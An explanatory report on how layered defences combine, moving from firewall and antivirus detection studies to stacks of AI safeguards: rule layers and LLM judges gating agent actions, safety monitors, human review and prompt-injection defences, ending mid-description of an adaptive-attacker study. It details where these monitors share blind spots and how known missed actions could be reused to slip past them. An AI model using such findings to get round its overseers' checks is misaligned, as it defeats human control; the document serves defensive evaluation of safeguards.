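Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, analysed tests that the testing company NSS Labs ran on 37 products from 24 vendors in 2012 and early 2013. Thirteen were endpoint products, such as antivirus software, which run on the computer they protect. The rest were network devices (intrusion prevention systems and firewalls), which inspect traffic before it reaches the computer. NSS Labs tested the products with working exploits, which are pieces of code or data that take advantage of a flaw in software. It sent up to 1,711 through each network device and 43 to each endpoint product.

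No product caught every exploit. Frei then counted the exploits that both products missed in each of 606 pairs. Only 19 pairs (3 percent) caught everything between them. Pairing still helped a great deal, since network devices missed 5.8 percent of exploits on average and pairs of them missed only 0.8 percent. But if the devices had failed independently, pairs would have missed only about 0.3 percent (5.8 percent squared). Multiplying the two products' miss rates gave too low a figure for 91 percent of all pairs. The figure was off by a factor of more than ten for 58 of them, and by a factor of 87 for the worst.

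The table compares pairs of products within each of the four tests. The values of φ, the failure correlation, are approximations calculated from Frei's averages and the number of exploits each product missed.

| Test | Average miss rate | Pair, if independent | Pair, measured | Measured ÷ predicted | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint products, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Intrusion prevention, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% | 2.6 | 0.12 |
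| Firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| Firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 5.8 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the individual miss rates predicted the combined miss rate most accurately for the endpoint products, even though their failures were the most correlated, because correlation raises the combined rate by a smaller proportion when individual miss rates are high. The prediction was least accurate for the 2013 firewalls, which had the lowest miss rates.

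In the 2013 test, eight exploits, or 0.47 percent, got past all nine firewalls. Frei's independence model predicted that none would get past more than three. The best single firewall missed 1.8 percent and an average pair missed 0.87 percent, so most of the benefit came from the second firewall. By Yang's measure, the nine firewalls amount to about 1.6 multiplication-equivalent layers. Even that figure assumes the attacker picks exploits at random, and someone who knew which eight to use could get through all nine firewalls every time.

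In the other three tests, no exploit got past every product. The most evasive exploits got past 11 of 16 intrusion prevention systems, 6 of 8 firewalls and 12 of 13 endpoint products.

Frei argues that most vendors draw on the same threat intelligence and research into software flaws, so their products have the same gaps. That is plausible, but the tests don't show whether it is true, and two other causes probably contributed. Some exploits are harder to catch than others, and some of the products were related. The 16 intrusion prevention systems came from only ten vendors, and several devices took part in more than one test. Frei paired every network device in one test with every one in the others, so at least nine of the 606 pairs match a product with itself or a later version of itself.

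The cause affects what a buyer should do. If vendors share their data, a product from a company that does its own research could catch the exploits that the others miss. If the exploits are hard to recognise, the buyer needs a product that works differently.

### Live attacks and the total detection rate

Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* (2014), were more optimistic about combining products. They measured the total detection rate, the share of attacks that at least one product catches, or 100 percent minus the joint miss rate. *ALDR* (2011), an earlier Columbia University paper, had proposed this measure for buyers choosing products. A product's contribution is the increase in the total detection rate when it is added to the existing products.

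The attacks were drive-by downloads, in which opening a web page is enough to infect the computer. Boggs and colleagues received about a million spam emails a day and opened the links on vulnerable virtual computers. When a computer became infected, they gave each product the part of the attack it was designed to check. The email went to a spam filter, the web addresses to four domain reputation services (which list dangerous sites), the network traffic to an intrusion detection system, and the downloaded file to antivirus engines.

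The researchers recorded 1,463 infections from 730 emails in five and a half weeks. Most of the emails varied only slightly, so they grouped them into 36 clusters, each presumably the work of one attacker. A product got credit for a cluster only if it raised an alert on every attack in it. By this standard, pairs of products overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance, and some pairs overlapped less.

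They illustrate this with a company that buys the best antivirus engine, which caught 29 of the 36 clusters, and the best domain reputation service, which caught 22. If the two products failed independently, both would miss 7/36 × 14/36 = 7.6 percent of clusters, or 2.7 of the 36. The two products actually both missed three, so together they caught 33. The spam filter, which caught 31 clusters on its own, caught all three of these, and the intrusion detection system would have caught two.

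The researchers also tested people on the same attacks. They replaced the dangerous links with harmless ones and sent an email from each cluster to ten people. Of the 360 recipients, 17 clicked. An average of 14 products detected each attack that fooled at least one person, compared with about 15 for all attacks. People and software therefore didn't seem to fail on the same attacks, although 17 clicks is very little evidence.

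Thirty-six clusters are also too few to establish that two products are independent. The φ between the antivirus engine and the reputation service is about 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction. If the true value were 0.3, the pair would miss about five clusters in 36 instead of three. The three products together missed none of the clusters, but their true joint miss rate could still be as high as 8 percent. Boggs and colleagues also picked the best antivirus engine and the best reputation service after seeing the results, which inflates the combination's measured performance.

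### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers describe correlation, and the two studies may well have found correlations of similar size. Frei calls the correlation significant because the joint miss rates were several times higher than they would be if the products failed independently, yet φ was only 0.05 to 0.24 within the four tests. Boggs and colleagues call the overlap slight, but a slight correlation can matter a great deal. In their example, one product catches 90 percent of attacks, another catches 80 percent, and φ is 0.2. They expect the pair to catch "slightly less than 98%", but the formula for two correlated layers gives 95.6 percent. The pair therefore misses 4.4 percent of attacks, compared with 2 percent if the products failed independently.

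The products also inspect different things. Frei's network devices all inspected the same traffic, whereas an antivirus engine examines a file and a reputation service looks up an address. Disguising the file doesn't change the address, which probably helps explain why the antivirus engine and the reputation service complemented each other so well. This difference can't explain the low average overlap, because 43 of the 49 products that Boggs and colleagues list were antivirus engines. About three quarters of the pairs were therefore two products that examined the same file.

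The choice of attacks may matter more. NSS Labs chose from a library of known exploits, some published before 2006. An old exploit that still gets past a firewall is probably one that several vendors have neglected. Boggs and colleagues tested whatever criminals were sending that day, when some vendors had already written a rule to detect it and others hadn't. The average product caught 11.3 of the 36 clusters at first and 27.3 after several weeks of further scans. When a product caught an attack late, the delay averaged 5.7 days. Testing the same attacks a week later would have produced much higher detection rates, and perhaps a different amount of overlap.

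A small sample can also miss rare shared weaknesses. The eight exploits that got past all nine firewalls were about 0.5 percent of the total. A weakness that affects 0.5 percent of attacks has only about a 16 percent chance of appearing among 36 clusters.

Neither study involved an adaptive attacker. NSS Labs used a fixed list of exploits and excluded previously unknown ones. The spam came from real criminals, but they sent it to every address they could find and weren't trying to beat particular defences. Boggs and colleagues expect reputation services and spam filters to start failing against attackers who write to chosen victims and use new, clean domains. Such an attacker would defeat two of the three layers in the study's successful combination with the same preparation, a common-cause failure that testing with mass spam can't reveal.

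The researchers also tested every product separately and calculated the joint miss rate afterwards, which leaves out the ways products can interfere with each other when they run together. Frei writes that combining products can't increase the joint miss rate, which is true of the calculation but not necessarily of products running together.

### Groups of antivirus engines

Two studies tested larger groups of antivirus engines. Both collected malicious files with honeypots, decoy computers that attackers mistake for real ones, and scanned them with VirusTotal, a service that runs many vendors' engines on each file. In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues sent each of 1,599 files from February to August 2008 to 32 engines daily for up to 30 days. They dropped the six worst engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining the rest.

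None of the remaining 26 engines caught every file on every day, but 25 percent of pairs and 52 percent of groups of three did. No file got past more than 14 engines on the same day, so any 15 engines together would have caught every file.

Combining engines also shortened the time a computer was exposed. Vendors add detection rules for a new file on different days, and a computer with two engines is at risk only until the faster vendor responds. However, VirusTotal passes the files it receives to vendors, so the daily scans may have helped the engines improve.

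The share of groups that missed anything fell faster than exponentially as the groups grew. Bishop and colleagues had no firm explanation and hoped that the curve might predict how well large groups perform. The curve doesn't by itself show that protection compounds even faster than multiplication predicts, because it tracks the share of groups with at least one miss, not the share of malicious files that get through. Part of its steepness comes from drawing groups from a pool of only 26 engines. If 14 of the 26 miss a certain file, then 28 percent of pairs miss it, 0.02 percent of groups of ten miss it, and no group of 15 can miss it.

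Bishop and colleagues' published figures show that the engines' misses overlapped more than they would have if the engines had failed independently. All 26 engines missed less than 10 percent of the files, and only ten missed 1 percent or more. If failures were independent, a pair's miss rate would be the product of its two engines' rates, so a pair could miss at least 0.1 percent of the files only if both engines were among those ten. That allows at most 45 such pairs, but the study found 131.

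Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the study with 922 files from August 2012 and 35 engines, having dropped seven of the original 42. Combining engines helped again, but less. Under 12 percent of pairs and under 24 percent of groups of three caught every file, and more than half of groups did so only when they had at least six engines. At least one file got past 31 of the 35 engines, so only with 32 engines was any group certain to catch it. The files and the list of engines had changed since 2008, so the comparison doesn't show whether antivirus products had become more alike.

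Neither study measured false alarms. A company could limit them by requiring two or three engines to agree before blocking a file, but it would then need more engines to catch as much. Cukier and colleagues found that for 90 percent of groups to catch everything, each group needed about 15 engines if one alarm was enough, 21 if two engines had to agree and 24 if three did. They also found that engines sometimes stopped detecting files they had caught earlier. One engine did this with 139 files, perhaps because its vendor had removed or simplified detection rules. A stack that passed a test last month can therefore start missing files it used to catch, even if attackers change nothing.

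Each of the 35 engines in Cukier and colleagues' study missed at most 1.3 percent of files. A few months earlier, the average product in the drive-by study had missed 69 percent of clusters on the first scan, and NSS Labs measured an average miss rate of 45 percent for endpoint products in the same year. Some of the gap comes from scoring, since the drive-by study gave no credit for catching most of a cluster. The attacks also differed greatly. Honeypots that imitate well-known flaws mostly collect malware that exploits those flaws, while the drive-by researchers caught new attacks within minutes of their arrival. A miss rate measured on one kind of attack is therefore very weak evidence about the miss rate on another, and the same is presumably true of φ.

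These measurements are also old. The attacks date from 2008 to early 2013, and Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics*, the page that offers the drive-by data to other researchers, warns that they are "ill suited" for testing current products. A φ of 0.2 from this period is therefore not a sound estimate for products sold in 2026, let alone for AI safeguards. The tests do show that separate companies can build products whose failures overlap enough to make the multiplicative prediction several times too low. Their method also works for AI safeguards if testers send the same attacks to every layer and record which attacks each one misses as well as how many.

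### Insurance claims and single controls

A laboratory test can't show whether organisations with more safeguards suffer fewer break-ins. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies that link security controls (products, settings or procedures) to incidents at real organisations. Seven of the studies were academic and eleven came from industry, mostly from insurers and security companies. The review excludes studies from before 2017, and all the records predate the AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026.

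The best predictors of trouble were how much of an organisation's systems outsiders could reach and how slowly it installed security updates. For example, the insurer Coalition found that customers with an unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to make a claim, and that those using software its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published the most direct comparison of controls. It matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims, and calculated how much less likely a claim was for organisations with each control.

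| Control | Reduction in the likelihood of a claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening (such as closing unneeded connections) | 5.58 times |
| Restricting administrator accounts | 2.92 times |
| Monitoring computers for attacks | 2.23 times |
| Staff training | 1.76 times |
| Email filtering | 1.56 times |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 times |

Multiplying these figures would not give the combined effect of the controls, because Marsh McLennan tested each control separately and made no adjustment for the others. An organisation that hardens its systems probably also restricts administrator accounts and trains its staff, so the 5.58 includes some of the benefit of those other controls and doesn't measure the effect of hardening alone. Multiplying the first three figures would make a claim appear 36 times less likely, and multiplying all six would make it appear 144 times less likely, but both results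 would count the shared benefit several times.

There is good evidence of this kind of confounding. In another study in the review, 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Asking users for a second proof of identity does not help a company restore its files after an attack. The likely explanation is that companies with multi-factor authentication are better run in general, and so better prepared to recover.

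Confounding can also make controls look useless. Banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks, because they hold money that criminals want. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in how often criminals abused its network. Dozens of measures of its security explained only another 3 percent. Those measures covered only what outsiders could see, so they may have missed the controls that mattered most.

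Multi-factor authentication shows how much the unit of measurement matters. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99 percent, but it ranked last of the eleven controls in Marsh McLennan's analysis. According to the review, some companies may have introduced it inconsistently, and Marsh McLennan's customers may have faced more capable attackers. Inconsistent use would let an attacker get around the control by finding accounts that lack it.

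Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Microsoft was testing its own product, and security companies are unlikely to publish evidence that their products don't work. Many of the industry reports also leave out details of their methods. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that the best-supported measures, prompt updates and careful configuration, are hard to sell.

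### A bundle of six controls in Israel

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate cause from effect and also examines several controls together. It uses an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021, which had an 81 percent response rate because firms were legally required to answer. The sample is the 993 firms that knew about cybersecurity guidance the government had issued in 2017. Each firm reported which of 20 controls it used and whether it had dealt with a cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

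Each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after the researchers adjusted for firm size, industry and internet use. This may be because firms often buy security after an attack, and firms that expect attacks buy more of it.

To get round this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many controls a firm has but should affect incidents only through those controls. They used whether the firm had fully implemented the 2017 guidance, which they treat as a sign of vigilance that predates the incidents in the survey. After the same adjustments, firms that had done so had 1.24 more controls than the others and were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have an incident. If the extra controls account for the whole difference, each one lowers the chance by 5.8/1.24 = 4.7 points.

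They then repeated the calculation for a bundle of six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. Vigilant firms were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six. Dividing the same 5.8 points by 0.154 gives an effect of 38 points for the whole bundle. For large firms that sell online and use cloud services, having all six lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent.

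This estimate depends on vigilance working only through the controls. A vigilant firm might also configure its controls better or respond faster to warnings, and the estimate would then include those benefits in the bundle's effect. Gandal and colleagues expect the opposite error, because some firms may have followed the guidance only after an attack, which would make it look less effective. Both errors are possible, and the survey data aren't enough to determine which is larger.

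Even without this problem, the estimate is imprecise. Its p-value is 0.09, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The outcome is also less serious than a breach, because the survey counted attacks that a firm's security team had stopped. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm.

The bundle is the closest these records come to a test of a stack, but it doesn't show how the controls combine. Gandal and colleagues compare firms that have all six controls with firms that lack at least one, and they draw no conclusions about individual controls. The six could reinforce each other, or one could account for nearly all of the effect. In their other analysis, which counts controls, they assume that each one lowers the chance by the same amount whatever else the firm has.

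Testing whether the benefits of two controls multiply would require comparing four groups of organisations: those with neither control, only the first, only the second, and both. Incidents are so rare that the groups would have to be very large. Suppose each control halves the rate of insurance claims on its own, and 0.2 percent of organisations with neither control make a claim, close to the 0.19 percent that the insurer At-Bay reported for customers running their own Microsoft email servers. With 25,000 organisations in each group, those with neither control would make 50 claims, and each group with one control would make 25. The group with both would make 12 or 13 claims if the benefits multiply, and 25 if the second control adds nothing. That difference would fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, even before allowing for confounding. An insurer with 100,000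 customers split evenly among the four groups therefore couldn't reliably determine whether the benefits of a single pair of controls multiply.

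## AI safeguard stacks measured on fixed test cases

Researchers have begun to test AI safeguards the way Frei tested firewalls. The most detailed of these is Yang's October 2026 study of gates, which approve or block the actions an AI agent proposes. Many developers check each action before it runs because an agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password with a single command.

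Yang tested five gates on the same 1,119 proposed actions. The gates should have blocked 560 of them. One gate was a layer of 174 written rules, each a text pattern that a program looks for in the action. The other four were LLM judges, which are language models asked to decide whether an action is acceptable. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). A gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human reviewer. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates.

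### Written rules and LLM judges

The rules missed 13.4 percent of the 560 dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5 percent. If they had failed independently, 1.4 percent of the actions would have got past both. The measured figure was 1.3 percent, or seven actions. Haiku also missed 10.5 percent. If Haiku and Opus had failed independently, both would have missed 1.1 percent of the actions, but 5.2 percent, or 29 actions, got past both.

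These figures count sending an action to human review as a catch. Yang also used a stricter score that counts it as a miss. The table gives the strict results, including the number of multiplication-equivalent layers (how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate) and the lowest value that number could take, which occurs when the layers' misses overlap completely.

| Stack | Actions missed, of 560 | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
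|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| All three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Each pair of judges amounted to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rules combined with any one judge amounted to between 1.86 and 2.09. The median failure correlation φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges, similar to the correlations that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured under attack, and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge.

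Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs of Claude models counted as 1.22 to 1.32 layers, while pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model counted as 1.34 to 1.44. This small advantage is doubtful because Yang has no record of which version of GPT-5.5 answered or when. Pairing a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with each of the others gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers on two of the three sets of actions.

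### What an extra layer adds

A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value in a stack. Under strict scoring, the three Claude judges together missed 32 actions. The rules would have caught 28 of these and GPT-5.5 would have caught 13, although the rules had a higher miss rate on their own than GPT-5.5.

Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. The pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all of the actions it newly caught were ones that all four judges already blocked. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of dangerous actions, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

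However, the rules did well mainly on familiar actions. The 1,119 actions came from three sets. Yang, who also built the rule layer, had tuned it on one set of 300. The second set had 630 actions, and the developers added missing rules as those actions exposed them. *AgentTrust* (2026), the paper that introduced the rule layer, reports 96.7 percent accuracy on this set but calls the result "not a zero-shot claim", meaning that the rules had already been adjusted to the cases. The rules missed about 6 percent of dangerous actions in each of these two sets. They missed 53 percent in the third set, which had 189 actions involving cloud services and other areas the rules did not target.

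If two layers fail independently, one that misses 53 percent of attacks can at best roughly halve its partner's misses, and a second judge may do as well or better. The rules with a judge significantly outperformed pairs of judges in all 12 of Yang's strict comparisons on the 630 familiar actions, but came out ahead in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar set. The overall miss rate of 13.4 percent averages these two very different sets, so a developer whose agents do unfamiliar work should expect a rate closer to 53 percent.

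### Why independence remains unproven

Combining the three sets also makes the rules and the judges look more independent than they may be. The rules did worst on the unfamiliar actions, where Opus missed only one of 87, while Opus did worse on the 630-action set, where the rules had few gaps left. These differences between sets hide some overlap in what the rules and Opus missed within sets. By Yang's published figures, if the two had failed independently within each set, they would have jointly missed about four actions instead of seven.

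A difference of three actions could easily be chance. When Yang adjusted for the set each action came from, a judge's odds of missing an action were 1.7 to 4 times higher if the rules had also missed it, but none of these results was statistically significant.

Failing to detect a correlation doesn't prove independence, so Yang also tested for independence directly. The main test required evidence that a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs passed under both scoring methods once Yang corrected for testing several pairs. All four passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.3, but Yang rejected that test as evidence because a pair of judges whose failures were clearly correlated also passed it.

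The rules did less well on another team's test set, 558 risky pieces of code from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, where every gate missed most of the cases. The rules paired with a judge fell a little under halfway from complete overlap to independence, while pairs of judges were much closer to complete overlap. Mixing rules with judges therefore still had an advantage over pairing judges, though the miss rates no longer multiplied almost perfectly.

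Yang also could not determine why the judges' failures overlap. One possible cause is that some actions are hard for every judge. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other gates missed it, and estimated that difficulty explained 32 to 62 percent of the judges' excess joint failures. The estimate depended on which gates Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang scored human review. Disguised commands did not explain the rest, since they fooled two judges at once less often than plain commands did.

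### Human review as a catch or a miss

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, far more than any other gate. It therefore scored as either an excellent judge or an ordinary one, depending on the assumed outcome of those reviews.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
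| Actions GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons on the 630-action set in which rules with a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang says the choice of method reversed five conclusions, although some are better described as changes of degree. The change in GPT-5.5's miss rate is the most serious. GPT-5.5 has the lowest miss rate of the four judges under both methods, but its lead over Opus shrinks from about nine percentage points to one.

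Neither method is right for every deployment. An escalation that lets the action proceed is a miss if nobody reviews the actions. If somebody does, the result depends on how often that person approves a dangerous action, which Yang didn't measure.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human reviewers using Claude Code, a programming agent that traditionally asked its user to approve risky commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests rejected about 5 percent.

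Anthropic intends the classifier to replace routine human approval, but its counts also show the effect of using both. The classifier missed 116 of the commands and the testers caught only six of those, so adding a human would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed.

If reviewers were as careless as these testers, GPT-5.5's miss rate in Yang's study would be about 8.7 percent, close to the strict figure. Reviewers who see only suspicious actions may do much better. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, developers should measure what reviewers do with escalations before counting them as catches.

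### Language models that make the same errors

Like Yang's judges, language models more generally tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Better judges may therefore miss fewer attacks but have a larger share of their misses in common. This agreement rate isn't φ, though, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

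Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to measuring the overlap that matters for a stack. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs. The average φ between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of effective votes then gives

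9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel.

A stack blocks an attack if any layer catches it, whereas in a vote one correct judge can lose to eight mistaken ones. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, so a stack of them would miss 5.1 percent, while each judge alone was wrong about a third of the time. The stack would equal about 2.6 multiplication-equivalent layers, making it far weaker than nine independent judges but much stronger than one.

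*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same difference with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, below the best model's 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A system that acts when any one model objects could benefit from that, but it would also act on every mistaken objection.

According to Kohli, difficulty accounts for only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, much less than Yang's 32 to 62 percent. But Kohli calls a question hard if people disagree about it, whereas Yang calls an action hard if other gates miss it. A blind spot that models share but people don't would therefore count as difficulty only under Yang's definition. Attentive human reviewers could help with such a blind spot, but another model probably wouldn't.

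Models also make similar mistakes in other fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people, even though events that surprise everyone raise the correlation between their errors too. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three medical models often unanimously chose a dangerous answer.

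### Layers for different threats

Layers can also complement each other by stopping different threats. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built simulated chatbot services with different defences and ran the same attacks against each. One had a filter that refuses messages containing suspicious phrases. Another had only usage limits, which restrict answer length, model choice and requests per second. The full stack had both, along with a login for the system's tools and a filter that removes passwords and personal data. The table shows how many weaknesses the tests detected.

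| Threat | No defence | Phrase filter | Usage limits | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised use of tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Disclosure of the system's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of computing power | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only the full stack dealt with unauthorised tool use. The two simpler services did not require a login for tools, and more message filters would not have made up for that.

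The usage limits look good at stopping jailbreaks and data leaks only because the test sent its attacks in rapid succession, and the limit on requests per second cut off the sequence before it finished. When Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 attacks slowly enough to avoid that limit, the usage limits blocked none of them. A developer who later relaxed the limit for paying customers could expose a data leak that went undetected in the original test.

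The phrase filter also lost its perfect score in the larger set, blocking only 4 of 20 jailbreak attempts and 5 of 100 reworded versions. The full stack did no better on these messages because its other defences protect different parts of the system. Placing a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the filter did not raise the measured rate either. However, the test detected refusals only by the filter's standard wording or an error code, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

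*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reports a stronger result for an agent that browses the web. Of 1,000 attacks, 86.9 percent got past the first layer, 39.2 percent got past the first two and 0.88 percent got past all three. The three layers target different kinds of attack, so the result depends heavily on the mix of attacks. The last layer stopped nearly everything that reached it, but many more attacks could get through if the test set had fewer of the kinds that layer targets.

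The most useful number for a developer deciding whether to keep a layer is the share of attacks it stops among those that got past the earlier layers. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the final check stopped about 60 percent of such attacks. The first filter cut the success of the simplest attacks by 78 percent but cut that of the most sophisticated by only 42 percent, so the attacks that reach the later layers are harder to stop on average.

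### Stacks with a fixed false-alarm rate

Yang's comparisons do not account for the extra false alarms that each gate adds. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, allowed each monitor or stack to flag only 1 percent of harmless requests. The test used seven monitors and 647 harmful requests, with each request worded three ways but keeping the same intent. The model refused 344 of the requests in their bluntest wording but answered them in another. The best single monitor missed 153 of these 344.

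Among pairs that blocked a request if either monitor flagged it, none did better. The best of these pairs missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores helped only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

Karne emphasises that the monitors share a blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than they would have if their failures were independent. For the best pair, though, the main obstacle was the false-alarm limit, which required making each monitor less sensitive. Even if the two monitors had failed independently, they would have missed 149 requests, hardly fewer than the best monitor alone. When each monitor was allowed its own 1 percent false-alarm rate, the pair missed only 108 requests but flagged 1.8 percent of harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, the best single monitor missed 116.

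The monitors also overlapped with the model's own refusal training. With the request wording that produced the most answers, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 26 percent of the refused requests and 4 percent of the answered ones. A developer who tests a monitor on all harmful requests will therefore overestimate how much protection it adds to the model.

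Retraining a monitor worked better than stacking. Karne trained one monitor on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its catch rate on new requests that the model answered rose from 24 to 89 percent. Its false alarm rate stayed at roughly 1 percent on ordinary requests but rose from 0.4 to 9.4 percent on harmless requests that contained alarming words.

Anthropic made the opposite trade in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first check that flags suspicious actions and a slower second check that can overrule it. The system blocks an action only if it fails both checks, so a dangerous action gets through if it passes either one. The second check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 percent.

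### From test cases to a live system

A fixed test can show which candidate layers overlap, what an extra layer would catch and whether an update has made the stack worse, but only if the developer runs every layer on every case, including cases another layer has already blocked. Logs from a live system usually lack this information. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) sorts outcomes by whether the model refused an attack or the surrounding software blocked it. This helps locate a weakness but doesn't show whether the software would also have stopped the attacks that the model refused.

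Miss rates measured on fixed test cases may not carry over to live use. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15 percent of one set of violations and 46 percent of attacks on AI agents, at almost the same false alarm rate. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 17 percent of 52 real dangerous actions by its agents. Because there were so few real actions, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 8 to 30 percent.

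A test set can also be too easy. When the DeepSeek judge in Yang's study could read a human-written description of each action, its misses on the unfamiliar set fell from seven to zero, because the descriptions often revealed the correct label. For the main results, Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. Yang also discarded 31 of the 224 candidate actions for that set because a person and a language model disagreed on their labels, which left the clearer cases.

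A test cannot show what a layer adds if hardly any attacks succeed without it. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards on, but the success rate with them off was only 0.09 percent. Small test sets also leave miss rates uncertain. For every judge, none of the 129 dangerous actions in Yang's tuning set got past both the rules and that judge, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

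Results can also go out of date without the developer noticing. During Yang's study, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches Yang had sent to the newer one, usually with no sign except a log entry. Versions of Sonnet differed even more. One missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms, while another, tested under somewhat different conditions, missed 21 and raised 76. The contrast between rules and judges stayed almost the same when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, so the pattern of overlap may last longer than the individual miss rates.

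A fixed set of test cases cannot measure how often an attacker who chooses what to send will succeed. As with Frei's firewalls, an attacker who knows which seven actions got past both the rules and Opus can send one of those every time.

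## AI safeguard stacks measured against attackers who adapt

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguard layers around two open-weight models against an adaptive attacker, first one layer at a time and then with the layers combined. Based on the separate tests, six of the layers together should have let through 47 percent of attacks, but 57 percent got through.

Two of the layers are text filters. The likelihood filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, and the anomaly filter blocks prompts with unusual tokens (the word fragments that models read). Two more are probes, small classifiers that read the target model's internal activity, one at an early stage of processing and one in the middle. The guard is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. The priming prompt is an extra instruction that encourages the target to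 refuse. The aggregator gives the target several altered copies of each prompt, checks whether most of the responses are refusals, and returns a response from the majority.

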